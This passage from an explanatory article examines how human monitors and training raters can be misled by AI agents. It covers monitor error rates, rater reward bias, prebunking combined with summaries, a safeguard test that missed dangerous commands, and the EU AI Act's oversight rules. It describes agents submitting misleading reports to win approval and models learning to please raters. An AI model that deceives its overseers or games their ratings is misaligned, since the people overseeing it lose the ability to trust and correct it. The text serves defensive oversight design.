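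A monitor can also be more suspicious when requests are rare, because she has fewer sound ones to recheck. To catch 90% of misleading requests, a monitor with a d-prime of 1.1 would have to send back about 57% of the sound ones. That is about 570 needless rechecks in a queue of 1,000 reports, but only about six a month if she handles ten major approvals in that time. As in code review, she should read the agent's own argument for approval last.

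### Rating outputs for training

A rater's mistakes have a different effect, because training reinforces whatever she scores highly. This can make a partial defence less useful than it looks. Suppose that a question is too hard for the model, and raters approve a confident wrong answer 65% of the time and an honest "I don't know" 20% of the time. If prebunking reduced approval of the wrong answer by 48%, to 34%, training would still favour it over the honest one, though less strongly. Prebunking would have to reduce its approval by about 69% to make the two equal. Telling raters to give more credit for honest uncertainty would also narrow the gap, by raising approval of the honest answer, and it wouldn't require them to detect anything.

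False alarms do harm here too. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 198 sound outputs along with 6 misleading ones, so nearly all of her rejections would push the model away from good answers. If prebunking made her distrust confident language in general, the model could learn to sound hesitant whether or not it was right.

Changing what raters see is safer. They can judge an answer from search results and quotations that a different system gathered, without being shown a verdict. The employer can also set aside a random share of outputs for automatic tests or slow expert checks, and compare the results with the ordinary ratings. If the model's scores from raters rise while its results on these checks stay flat, it is probably learning to please the raters. Prebunking is still useful for the experts, as long as nobody trains the model on their scores.

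### Combining the two defences

Using both defences should help most when each makes up for a weakness in the other. If their effects multiplied in the earlier illustration, a misleading record would succeed about 7% of the time (0.65 × 0.52 × 0.20) when the summary kept the decisive detail. The advantage of using both shrinks as the summary omits more, because training can't help a monitor recognise a fact it leaves out.

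| Decisive details lost | Prebunking only | Summary only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 13% | 7% |
| 9% | 34% | 21% | 15% |
| 24% | 34% | 34% | 29% |
| 46% | 34% | 53% | 50% |

In the last row, adding the summary makes a trained monitor considerably worse off. Even the first row may be too optimistic, because multiplying the effects assumes the two defences stop different attempts. If the lesson and the summary both work mainly against flattery, the summary adds little to the lesson.

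Anthropic's test shows that two safeguards can miss many of the same dangerous commands. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and these were also harder for people to recognise. The human testers caught only 6 of them (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked (15%). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Using both safeguards would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% with auto mode alone to just 89.6%.

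Two badly chosen defences can interfere with each other. If training teaches the reviewer to notice flattery and urgency, rewriting the agent's report in neutral language removes those warning signs but leaves the false claim about permissions in place.

A better pair of defences for the login change would limit the agent's report to five claims and train the reviewer to ask what each one leaves out. The limit gives her time to check the claims, and the training directs her to the unsummarised permission files. A second reviewer also helps if she works separately. If two people each approve a misleading change 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve it only 9% of the time. If both start from the agent's report, the figure will be closer to 30%.

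### What the EU will require of human overseers

European law will soon require some organisations to prepare their monitors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring and biometric identification. Article 14 would not normally apply to reviewing an online shop's login page.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

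On automation bias, this requirement asks for something close to an advance warning. It doesn't mention worked examples, refreshers or testing whether overseers catch mistakes, and it treats overreliance as a human tendency without addressing systems that try to encourage it. A company could satisfy the wording about awareness by showing overseers a slide on automation bias once a year. Judging by the evidence from phishing and medicine, that would probably change little. But the broader duty to make oversight effective gives a company good reason to do more, for instance by planting known errors and counting how many its overseers find.

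Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider two checks disproportionate.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two start dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The amending law, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also exempts most high-risk systems already in use before the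 rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
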